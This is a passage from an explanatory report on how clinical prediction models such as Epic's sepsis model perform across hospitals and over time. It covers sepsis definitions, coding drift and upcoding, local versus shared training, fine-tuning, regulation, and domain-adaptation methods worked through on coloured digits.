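The definition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 encounters, which found that the model's performance varied across nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

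Epic responded to the Michigan result by pointing to a randomised trial in an emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, discussed in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. Patients in the trial got antibiotics sooner when staff saw the alerts. This is a fair reply to the claim that the model was useless, since a model with a mediocre AUC can still prompt staff to act, but it doesn't address the criticism of the label.

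*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Epic began work on a new version in February 2021 and changed the label to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Version 2, released in 2022, also uses a more flexible kind of model, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

Version 2 did much better than version 1 in outside testing. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. The study can't show how much the new label contributed, because Epic also changed the algorithm and the training data. The comparison also favours version 2, because the researchers scored both versions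 against the consensus definition, which only version 2 was trained to predict.

Version 2 still needs a threshold set for each hospital. The threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged at that detection rate had sepsis.

A cleaner measurement of the label's effect comes from Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston, then scored the same predictions against three definitions:

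| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 (the international consensus) | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

Changing the definition moved the AUC by 0.09 for the same model, patients and hospitals. Epic's figures for version 1 differed from Michigan's by 0.13 to 0.20, so a difference in definitions could plausibly explain a good part of that gap.

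The new label no longer depends on coders, but it still depends on doctors. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers apply it to records, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody recognised count as healthy. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers suspect some of the Epic model's inputs also reflect clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. Version 1 of the model used antibiotics as a predictor.

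Results for version 2 are mixed on this point. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC fell by 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they cut off predictions at the order for blood cultures or antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut them off at the first lactate order.

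By Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### When codes affect payment

Software changes and new code books alter records without anyone intending to influence a model, but payment gives people a reason to change the codes they record. The clearest evidence comes from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. It pays private plans a monthly sum for each member that depends on a risk score calculated from the member's recorded diagnoses.

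Medicare estimates the formula from patients in its traditional programme, where most payments to doctors don't depend on the diagnosis. It then applies the formula to private plans, which earn more for many additional diagnoses. In this report's terms, Medicare trains a prediction model at one site and uses it at another, where recording habits differ because of the model.

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, estimated that members of private plans have risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have in the traditional programme. On a payment of $10,000, that is an extra $600 to $1,600 for no difference in health. They looked at how the average score of everyone in a county changed as private plans grew there, because private plans may attract healthier people, which would make a direct comparison of the two groups misleading. If people had only moved from one programme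 to the other, the county average should have stayed the same, but it rose.

Higher scores are not necessarily fraudulent. A plan can send a nurse to a member's home to look for conditions that no doctor has recorded, and those conditions may be real. Stanford's fuller coding of low platelets matched the laboratory results more closely than Toronto's did. But even when the added codes are accurate, a model trained before the coding changed will overestimate the risk of patients who have the code, as with the invented hospital's billing code.

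Sepsis codes show the same kind of drift. Rhee and colleagues (2017) compared billing codes with clinical data from 409 US hospitals between 2009 and 2014. Sepsis incidence rose by about 10% a year according to the codes but did not change significantly according to the clinical data. Greater awareness of sepsis, as well as payment, may explain some of this difference. Epic's first training data came from 2013 to 2015, so its label came from a period when the code's meaning had recently been changing.

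One reply is that such changes are usually slow or announced in advance. In 2009 the US government set a date for adopting ICD-10, and after postponements hospitals had more than six years to prepare. A hospital also knows when it will replace its record software. Medicare announced in 2023 that it would remove from its risk formula some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often, and it phased in the change over three years. Nestor's results partly support this reply. With expert grouping, logistic regression never fell more than 0.01 below its first-year AUC in a decade that included the change of record system.

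An announcement is most useful when people can predict what the new records will mean. For example, staff could have matched the two heart-rate items before MetaVision went live, but nobody could have known in 2014 how coders would use ICD-10. Retraining a model also has to wait until enough patients have passed through the new system.

Slow changes are easier to correct but easier to miss, which is a reason for repeated local testing. They may also be uneven. Medicare reduces all private plans' risk scores by 5.9% to allow for heavier coding, but Geruso and Layton found that some kinds of plan code more intensively than others. With a uniform correction, Medicare therefore still overpays the plans that code most and can underpay those that code least. A hospital that recalibrates a model for all its patients at once has the same problem if only some of its wards have changed how they write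 their notes.

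## Models trained at the hospital where they are used

Because records differ so much between hospitals and between software versions, a hospital might do better to train a model on its own patients and not ask whether it works elsewhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue for roughly this position in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. Later studies support part of it. Local data usually improve a model, but a hospital with few cases tends to do best by combining its data with other hospitals'.

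### The case for a local model

The argument has four premises:

1. A clinical model is worth having if it helps patients at the hospital that uses it.
2. Success at other hospitals is only a proxy for that. Journals ask for it partly because it interests more readers, and vendors prize it because it lets them sell one product to every hospital.
3. For many problems, practices vary too much for one model to work well everywhere, so a model built for all hospitals gives up accuracy at each.
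4. Information about local practice often predicts outcomes well, and a model meant for use at the bedside shouldn't ignore it.

If these are right, a hospital should ask whether a model works for its own patients and keeps working.

Futoma and colleagues imagine a large referral hospital, Hospital A, that builds a model to find patients at high risk of a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A study of new patients there finds that the model helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results because A has a policy controlling antibiotic use and B doesn't. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for A to give up a model that works at A.

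They don't explain how the policy came to affect the model's predictions, but it could happen like this. Suppose hospital A reserves a strong antibiotic for its sickest patients. Of 1,000 patients, 100 get the drug and 5 of those catch the infection, so the model learns a risk of 5% for patients given the drug. Doctors at hospital B give the same drug to 500 of 1,000 patients, most of them less sick, and the model predicts 25 infections among them when only 10 occur.

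The first premise is hard to dispute. The second leaves out one use of an external test, which is to show what a model depends on. In the example, A's staff could have learned from the model's failure at B that it relied on the antibiotic policy, which they need to know if they ever change that policy. The third and fourth premises are empirical.

Futoma and colleagues add that a local model has to perform well on later patients at the same hospital, and that staff have to monitor it. If hospital A drops its antibiotic policy, it has to update the model. They also say that researchers who want to understand a disease, for example by looking for biomarkers, should keep practice-specific variables from influencing the result, and that some tasks, such as detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs, may suit a single model for all hospitals.

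However, A may not notice when its own practice changes. Futoma and colleagues write that A's staff "should know to update" the model, but the committee that ends an antibiotic policy may not know that a model depends on it. Many changes, such as the gradual rise in sepsis coding in US hospitals, don't go through a committee. Shared models can also fail when local practice changes, but a model that uses more information about local practice can lose more accuracy, so the case for using one depends on how good the hospital's monitoring is.

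### What local features and outside data add

Wiens, Guttag and Horvitz (2014), in *A study in transfer learning*, tested the third and fourth premises on *Clostridium difficile*, a real infection of the kind in the example. They used 132,853 admissions to three hospitals in one US network, about 1% of which led to a positive test. They trained models on one year of data to predict the infection from what staff knew at admission, then tested them on the next year's data.

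The records contained 578 yes-or-no features, but only 256 occurred at all three hospitals. Most of the others identified a ward, a doctor or a medicine. To use all the data, the team fitted a model of this form for each hospital:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w·x + v·z

Here p is the risk of infection, x holds the features that the hospital shares with at least one of the others, and z holds those found only at that hospital. For patients from the other hospitals, z is zero. These patients help to estimate the shared weights w, while the local weights v depend on the hospital's own patients. The table gives the AUCs.

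| Hospital | Infections in training year | Own data only | Other two hospitals only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 180 beds) | 82 | 0.775 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Medium (about 250 beds) | 161 | 0.811 | 0.791 | 0.822 |
| Large (over 900 beds) | 426 | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.811 |

The small hospital's model performed better when trained on other hospitals' data than on its own. The large hospital's model performed much worse when trained only on data from the other two, and adding their data to its own did not improve it. Training on data from all three gave the best result, or came within 0.003 of it, at every hospital, so a hospital doesn't have to choose between a local model and a shared one. The small hospital's figures are less certain because it had only 94 infections in the test year.

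Local features mattered most at the large hospital. When Wiens and colleagues removed the 177 features found only there and kept the same training patients, the AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.776. This supports the fourth premise, but less than it might appear to, because 95 of the 177 features were medicines that patients took at home. Those are medical facts missing from the other hospitals' data rather than the large hospital's own practices.

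*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) tests habits more directly, by predicting death in intensive care with and without information about the pattern of measurements. It scores the models by *log loss*, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. In data from the Boston hospital described in earlier sections, measurement patterns reduced log loss by 0.0056. When the researchers tested the Boston model on data from many US hospitals, the patterns no longer helped on average (log loss rose by 0.0011, a difference that could be chance). They improved predictions at 48% of those hospitals.

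But when the researchers trained on the many hospitals instead, measurement patterns helped at hospitals held out of training and in Boston, where they cut log loss by 0.0038. They still helped when the researchers reduced the training set to 7,762 patients, so the variety of hospitals probably mattered more than the number of patients. Some measurement habits seem to be common to many hospitals, and a model trained at one hospital can't separate these from purely local ones. This is evidence against a strong reading of the third premise.

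Futoma and colleagues also suggest that a method can work at another hospital even if the trained model doesn't. The best evidence for this is *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records* (2018), by Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues. They converted records of 216,221 hospital stays in San Francisco and Chicago to one file format but kept each hospital's own codes. Then they trained separate neural networks at each hospital on patients' entire records. A day after admission, the networks predicted death in hospital with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.93, compared with 0.85 and 0.86 for a conventional model with 28 variables.

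This approach saves the work of matching codes between hospitals, but Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting models are hard to transfer to other sites. They also split patients into training and test sets at random, so both sets covered the same years. The results therefore don't show that the models would stay accurate over time, which is the one kind of generalisation that Futoma and colleagues insist on.

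### Losses at new intensive care units

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when used at new hospitals. They matched the variables across four databases, one Dutch, one Swiss and two American, which together held 334,812 intensive-care stays. The models predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis. At new hospitals, the AUC sometimes fell by up to 0.200. Training on the other databases combined usually gave about the same AUC as training on the best single one, which is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which one will be best. But the models trained on combined data often overestimated risk.

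The team also tried five training methods designed to make models generalise, mostly by favouring relationships that hold at several hospitals. None was consistently better than ordinary training on pooled data. One raised the AUC for kidney injury at the Swiss hospital from 0.683 to 0.754, but lowered it on one of the American databases from 0.804 to 0.656.

A model can also perform well at a new hospital and still do worse than one trained there. A sepsis model trained on the larger American database had an AUC of 0.749 on its own data and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough patients.

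A newer method did somewhat better. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine databases with 400,000 patients from three continents. *Anchor regression* chooses the model that minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + (γ − 1) Σₛ nₛ r̄ₛ²,

where yᵢ is an observed outcome, ŷᵢ is its prediction, and r̄ₛ is the average error at site s, which has nₛ observations. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model whose predictions are too high on average at one site and too low at another.

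A tree-based version reduced the squared error in predicting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, by about 1% at several of the new sites and about 3% at a Chinese children's hospital, which differed most from the training data. These are the gains with a well-chosen γ. Hospitals might not get the full benefit, because the usual way of choosing γ, holding out one training database at a time, gave values that were too small for the most unusual sites.

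Models do not always perform much worse on data from elsewhere. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) compared models trained on three American databases. Each did best on its own data, but the AUC fell by only 0.010 to 0.018 for the model that transferred best and 0.041 to 0.048 for the one that transferred worst.

### Three ways to adopt a COVID-19 model

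A hospital that gets a model from elsewhere can use it as it is, change the threshold for raising an alarm, or *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on data from local patients. *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared these options at four English NHS trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. The model was a small neural network meant to detect 85% of COVID-19 cases among emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs.

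The table averages results over the models from the other three trusts, except in the "local only" column, which is for a model trained entirely at the trust itself. Changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

| Trust | AUC, as is | AUC, fine-tuned | AUC, local only | Cases detected, as is | New threshold | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 | 76% | 80% | 81% |
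| Portsmouth | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 | 67% | 79% | 80% |
| Birmingham | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 | 71% | 88% | 86% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Fine-tuning raised the AUC by 0.02 at most. Changing the threshold made a much bigger practical difference. In Birmingham, a new threshold raised detection from 71% to 88% without any change to the model, but also caused more false alarms. If a hospital can adjust only one thing when it imports a model, it should probably adjust the threshold.

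The local models had the highest AUC at the three larger trusts, but they were trained on twice as many local patients as the fine-tuned ones. At Bedfordshire, which had only 85 cases for training, fine-tuning on about half of them did better than training from scratch. That difference could be chance, because the test set there had only 29 cases. The models used "as is" were also partly adjusted to each site, because Yang and colleagues rescaled each trust's measurements using that trust's own averages.

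Other comparisons show a larger benefit from local data. In *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models*, a model trained in Boston had an AUC of 0.86 at another hospital. A model trained at that hospital had an AUC of 0.92, and the Boston model reached 0.93 after fine-tuning.

### Foundation models and automated adaptation

A health-record foundation model learns general patterns from millions of records, usually by predicting what comes next in each. A hospital can then train a simple model on the foundation model's output for each local task. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested a foundation model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They tested it at the Boston hospital and at the Toronto children's hospital where coders left so many blood abnormalities uncoded,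 and averaged the AUC over eight prediction tasks, including death, readmission and anaemia.

| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees trained on all local data | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, with only the final step trained locally | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model, further trained on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the improvement in the last row was statistically significant. The further training didn't need labelled outcomes. Further training on 10% of Toronto's patients or 40% of Boston's produced a model about as good as a foundation model trained from scratch on all of that hospital's data.

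The local decision trees still predicted long stays best at both hospitals. That may be because length of stay depends heavily on how a hospital runs, though one task is weak evidence. The Stanford model also couldn't read many local codes. In Toronto, it processed 51% fewer recorded events than a local foundation model.

Moving a model to another hospital can fail for mundane reasons. *FoMoH* (2025) set out to test two published foundation models on new hospitals' records, but left one out because the units of its laboratory values were unclear.

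*Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) describes a model that handles incompatible codes by turning records into text. After fine-tuning on 10% of a new institution's training data, it did about as well on average as a model whose developers had matched the variables by hand. When fine-tuned on all the data, both came close to models trained only at that institution. For a hospital with plenty of data, the main benefit of starting from a shared model was therefore convenience.

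Software can now do much of the adaptation. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MedAdaptAgent*, built a system in which a language model inspects an imaging model and some local images, then chooses adjustments and tries them. The system replaces the original imaging model only if the adapted version does better on local evidence. With 20 labelled local images, the average Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, rose from 0.483 to 0.774 across ten transfers to new data.

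Three transfers in which the original model was useless, scoring below 0.1, account for 63% of the total gain. Two transfers in which it already scored about 0.8 showed no gain. Some of the scores may be too high, because slices from the same patient could appear in both the labelled and the test images.

Hospitals that adapt models by hand can also use the system's rule of keeping the original model unless there is clear evidence that an adapted version is better. In classification tasks with 12 to 18 labelled images, picking whichever version scored highest on those images made performance on new images worse in 13 of 52 cases. The system's rule reduced this to 9. Gu and colleagues conclude that hospitals still need an independent test on local patients.

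### How much local data a hospital needs

Londschien and colleagues describe three ranges. With very few local patients, a hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model, and with a great many it should ignore outside data. For a linear model, refitting means minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢβ)² + α‖β − β₀‖²

over the local patients, where β₀ holds the outside model's weights, β the new ones, and α controls how strongly the new weights stay near the old. As local patients accumulate, the first term outweighs the second and the model becomes increasingly local.

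The ranges depend on how unusual the hospital is. At the Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted creatinine as well as one trained on six large databases of mostly adult patients. A typical adult unit would get more from the outside data. Londschien and colleagues cite a finding by Burger and colleagues that quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

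The number of labelled examples a model needs can understate how much data a hospital must collect. In Guo's study, 128 labelled admissions were enough for the further-trained Stanford model to match decision trees trained on all the local data, but half of those admissions had the outcome being predicted. Only 0.57% of the Toronto admissions ended in death, so collecting 64 deaths would take about 11,000 admissions.

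More than half of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Wiens and colleagues calculate that, with an average stay of 4.8 days, such a hospital can admit fewer than 8,000 patients a year, so an outcome that affects 1% of them gives at most 80 cases. The small hospital in their study had about that many cases, and the model trained on its own data performed the worst of its three models.

A small hospital can still pool data with its neighbours, or take a model trained on many hospitals and set a local threshold. The hospital that is nearest or seems most similar isn't always the best source of data. In Wiens's study, the small hospital was 10 miles from the medium one and shared more features with it, but data from the large hospital 50 miles away seemed to transfer better. Some units lack the digital systems to train a model. *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve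 Patient Outcome Prediction* suggests that they use a pretrained model directly and accept weaker results, which is reasonable only if somebody can check how weak the results are. The next section discusses another option, methods that adapt a model without new labels.

### Repeated local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, propose a procedure that would answer the objection about unnoticed changes. They call it recurring local validation and borrow it from the software industry, where companies routinely monitor and update the models they run:

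1. Before using a model, the hospital runs it on its own past records and compares the predictions with what happened.
2. The hospital then runs the model in "silent mode" on current patients, recording the predictions without showing them to staff.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the data from the silent phase.
4. Once staff are using the model, the hospital repeats the test at regular intervals and updates the model when performance falls.

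Youssef and colleagues go further than Futoma's group and suggest that external tests may be unnecessary, especially for models that use information about how a hospital delivers care. That goes too far, because a hospital choosing between products needs some evidence before it installs one, and a model's failure elsewhere can reveal a dependence on local practice that local tests would miss until that practice changed.

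The procedure also leaves open how often to test and how large a fall should prompt an update. A small hospital may have too few cases to test often or to detect a small fall. A hospital that admits 7,600 patients a year, 1% of whom have the outcome, sees about six cases a month. By the formula that Yang's team used for its intervals, an AUC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of about 0.21 either way when measured over one month, and 0.06 when measured over a year. Even a year of data might not show a loss of accuracy as large as the loss that Wiens's large hospital had without its local features.

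Such a hospital can check its inputs much sooner. If the share of patients receiving an antibiotic doubles in a month, the change will appear in hundreds of records, even if only six patients caught the infection. An input check can't establish whether the model has become less accurate, but it can give staff a reason to investigate. To check outcomes, small hospitals with similar practices could pool their results, although a pooled average could hide a failure at one of them.

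Alerts can distort these tests, as they can distort the retraining of a system like CONCERN. If alerts lead staff to prevent many of the predicted events, a good model may seem to have got worse.

### What the law requires

Article 10(4) of the EU AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use, as far as the system's purpose requires. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data reflecting that setting is presumed to meet this requirement. These rules favour local data but don't oblige a vendor to retrain its model at every hospital. A hospital that develops a high-risk system for its own use counts as the provider and has the same duty.

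These requirements don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Regulators once assumed that medical software would stay fixed after approval, which makes repeated updating awkward. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without reapplying. Under the FDA's final guidance, the plan should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and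 risks. The changes can differ from one hospital to another, so a vendor could get approval in advance to fine-tune its model at each site. The rules apply only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device, which excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions.

The EU Act similarly doesn't count a change as a substantial modification if the provider planned it and documented it in the original assessment. A hospital that makes an unplanned substantial change to a high-risk system it has bought can take on the provider's legal duties, so before fine-tuning it should check whether the vendor's documents cover the change.

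## Coloured digits: using an unstable feature without new labels

Fine-tuning a model for a new hospital requires local patients whose outcomes are known, and a small hospital may need years to collect enough of them. Records without outcomes accumulate much faster, so researchers have looked for ways to learn how an unstable feature relates to the outcome at a new site using only unlabelled data. A common test uses pictures of red and green digits, because researchers can control exactly how the unstable feature, colour, changes.

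### A colour that reverses its meaning

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built this benchmark from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%, so even a perfect digit classifier would predict the label correctly only 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that red went with label 1 and green with label 0 for 80% of images at one training site, 90% at the other, and only 10% at the test site.

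Shape is the stable feature here, and colour is the unstable one. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all the training data, so it favours colour, which predicts the label better than shape does at both training sites. The table shows the results when the relationship between colour and label reverses.

| Model | Accuracy at the training sites | Accuracy at the test site |
|---|---|---|
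| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Colour is still very informative at the test site. Anyone who knew about the reversal could read red as 0 and green as 1 and be right 90% of the time.

### Keeping shape and discarding colour

*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for a set of features, Φ, for which a single classifier, w, is the best possible one at every training site:

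minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argminᵥ Rₑ(v∘Φ) for every training site e.

Rₑ is the average error at site e, w∘Φ means applying the classifier w to the features Φ, and v is any alternative classifier. Colour fails this condition because the best estimate of the chance that a red digit has label 1 is 80% at one site and 90% at the other. Shape satisfies it because the best estimate for a high digit is 75% at both sites.

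This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

In this version, Φ is the whole model and w is a number that multiplies its output. If scaling the output up or down would reduce the error at some site, the gradient with respect to w is not zero there, and training adds a penalty weighted by λ. A model that gives every red digit an 85% chance of label 1 is overconfident at the first site and underconfident at the second, so it is penalised at both.

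IRM was about 17 points less accurate at the training sites, but it avoided the collapse at the test site. This works only if the unstable feature's relationship to the label differs between training sites. If colour had matched the label 80% of the time at both, it would have looked as stable as shape. Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that the method finds stable relationships covers only linear models, and it requires more training sites as the model gets larger. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM can fail even on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour is the stable feature.

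### Learning the new meaning of colour from shape

In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood and colleagues proposed a way to keep colour and relearn its meaning at the new site. They call it *Stable Feature Boosting*, and it has five steps:

1. At the training sites, train a predictor that uses only stable features, and extract the unstable features separately.
2. At the new site, use the stable predictor to give every case a *provisional label* (usually called a pseudo-label).
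3. Learn how the provisional labels vary with the unstable feature at that site.
4. Correct the result for errors in the provisional labels.
5. Combine it with the stable prediction.

Suppose the test site supplies 1,000 unlabelled images. Half are red, and half show high digits (5 to 9). The stable predictor gives high digits a 75% chance of label 1 and low digits a 25% chance. Because the association between colour and label has reversed, only 150 of the 500 red images show high digits. The average provisional label is therefore (150 × 0.75 + 350 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.40 for the red images and 0.60 for the green images.

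A red image's true chance of having label 1 is lower than 0.40, because the provisional labels contain errors that pull both averages towards the middle. Write U for the unstable feature, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the provisional one. Let ε₁ be the share of true 1s that get a provisional 1, and ε₀ the share of true 0s that get a provisional 0. The correction is

P(Y = 1 | U) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

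The method can estimate ε₀ and ε₁ without true labels, provided that the stable predictor's probabilities are accurate. If a computer drew each provisional label at random using those probabilities, it would give a 1 to about 375 high digits and 125 low ones. Of these 500 images, 75% of the high digits and 25% of the low ones would truly have label 1, or 312.5 on average. The site also has 500 true 1s in total, so ε₁ = 312.5/500 = 0.625, and ε₀ is the same by symmetry. The corrected chance of label 1 is

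- for red, (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10
- for green, (0.60 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.90

Both are exactly right. To combine colour with the stable feature S, the method uses

logit P(Y = 1 | S, U) = logit P(Y = 1 | S) + logit P(Y = 1 | U) − logit P(Y = 1),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). This amounts to multiplying the odds from the two features and dividing by the overall odds. For a high red digit, shape gives odds of 3 to 1 and colour gives 1 to 9, while the overall odds are even. The combined odds are 1 to 3, or a 25% chance of label 1.

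| Image | Shape alone | Shape and corrected colour | Shape and uncorrected colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| High digit, red | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| Low digit, red | 25% | 4% | 18% |
| High digit, green | 75% | 96% | 82% |
| Low digit, green | 25% | 75% | 33% |

With the correction, the predictions follow colour and are right 90% of the time. Without it, adding colour never moves a prediction across 50%, so accuracy stays at 75%, the same as with shape alone.

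Provisional labels that are right only 62.5% of the time produced a colour classifier that is right 90% of the time. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled data and under three conditions, the method finds the best possible predictor from the two features. Its estimates can still be wrong when the sample is small, because dividing by 0.25 multiplies any sampling error by four. If the red images had averaged 0.45 instead of 0.40, the method would have estimated their chance of label 1 as 30% instead of 10%.

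### Three conditions that hospitals can break

A given value of the stable feature has to imply the same risk at the new hospital as it did in training. A blood test can fail this requirement even if its error rates are the same everywhere. Suppose a test is positive for 75% of ill patients and 25% of well ones at every hospital, and half the patients at the training hospitals are ill. A positive result there means a 75% risk. At a new hospital where only 10% of patients are ill, 30% test positive, and a quarter of those are ill. The method would still assign them a 75% risk, and would estimate that 40% of the hospital's patients are ill. The digits avoid this problem because half the images have label 1 at every site.

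The stable feature also has to be informative at the new hospital. It is uninformative in a specialist unit that admits only patients with a positive test, because the stable predictor gives every patient there the same risk. The provisional labels then carry no information about who is ill, so ε₀ + ε₁ equals 1 and the correction would divide by zero.

Finally, the stable and unstable features have to be independent given the outcome. If they are a blood test and a billing code, ill patients must be equally likely to have the code whether they test positive or negative, and the same must hold for well patients. A clerk who reads the test result before choosing the code breaks this condition. In the extreme case, the clerk codes exactly the patients who test positive. If half of patients test positive and the other numbers are as in the digit example, the provisional labels of coded patients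 average 0.75, and the corrected risk is (0.75 − 0.375) / 0.25 = 1.5. The algorithm caps this at 1 and so treats the code as proof of illness, although a quarter of coded patients are well. A careful user might notice an impossible value like 1.5, but a weaker dependence would give a wrong answer that looks plausible.

Independence is probably the condition that fails most often in hospital data. Among patients with the same illness, the sickest tend to have the most abnormal results and the most tests. Staff also decide what to order and record partly based on earlier results.

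A counterexample from Eastwood and colleagues, adapted here to hospitals, shows why the condition matters. At each of two hospitals, half the patients test positive and, independently, half have a billing code. The ill patients at the first hospital are those who test positive and have the code, while at the second they are those who test positive and lack it. The unlabelled records look the same, and half of those who test positive are ill at each hospital, but among them the code indicates illness at the first and no illness at the second. No method can tell the hospitals apart without outcomes or other outside information, much as records alone can't separate physiology from the care process.

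Adaptation can still help when the condition is broken. In simulated data where the unstable feature depended directly on the stable one, it raised accuracy from 74.9% to 88.6%. Eastwood and colleagues argue informally that the correction should usually help in such cases, but they have not proved it.

### Results on digits, pictures and tumour slides

On the coloured digits, Stable Feature Boosting reached 88.1% accuracy at the test site, compared with 69.7% for IRM. A model trained on labelled images from the test site, which Eastwood and colleagues call an oracle, reached 89.9%. Stable Feature Boosting therefore gained nearly all the accuracy that colour could add, without any new labels.

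The team also varied how often colour matched the label at the test site. The table compares the method with a simpler one, which retrains an IRM model on its own predictions.

| Colour matches the label | IRM | IRM, retrained on its own predictions | Stable Feature Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.3% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.2% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% (no relation) | 69.9% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
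| 10% | 69.6% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

When colour was very informative, simple retraining gained almost as much as Stable Feature Boosting. When colour was useless, retraining lost about six points, while Stable Feature Boosting lost less than one. Retraining also requires a reasonably stable model to start from. When an ordinary model that relied on colour was retrained on its own predictions, its accuracy at the reversed site fell from 16.4% to 9.9%.

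Tests of the individual steps support the theory. Adaptation without the correction raised accuracy from 70.6% to 78.0%, and adding the correction raised it to 83.4%. Calibrating the stable predictor as well raised it to 84.9%. Repeating the procedure five times, using the improved predictions as new provisional labels, raised it to 88.7%, although the proof doesn't cover repeated rounds.

These results are somewhat optimistic for two reasons. The dataset is designed so that shape and colour are independent given the label. The researchers also chose every method's training settings using labelled images from the test site, which a hospital without local labels couldn't do. They describe using these images as "far from ideal" but hard to avoid with this benchmark.

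The gains were smaller on more realistic data. One test used photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, with each style held out of training in turn. Adaptation raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points on every held-out style, even though the data were not designed to make the features independent.

The only medical test was detecting tumours in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Ordinary training and IRM both scored 90.2% at the test hospital, and Stable Feature Boosting scored 90.3%. Earlier work had reported only about 70% for the first two methods. Eastwood and colleagues gained about 20 points by training more slowly and stopping sooner, so tuning mattered far more than the choice of method on this dataset. They point out that their method can help only where relying on unstable features does harm,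 and relying on them apparently did very little harm here.

### Causal features compared with all features

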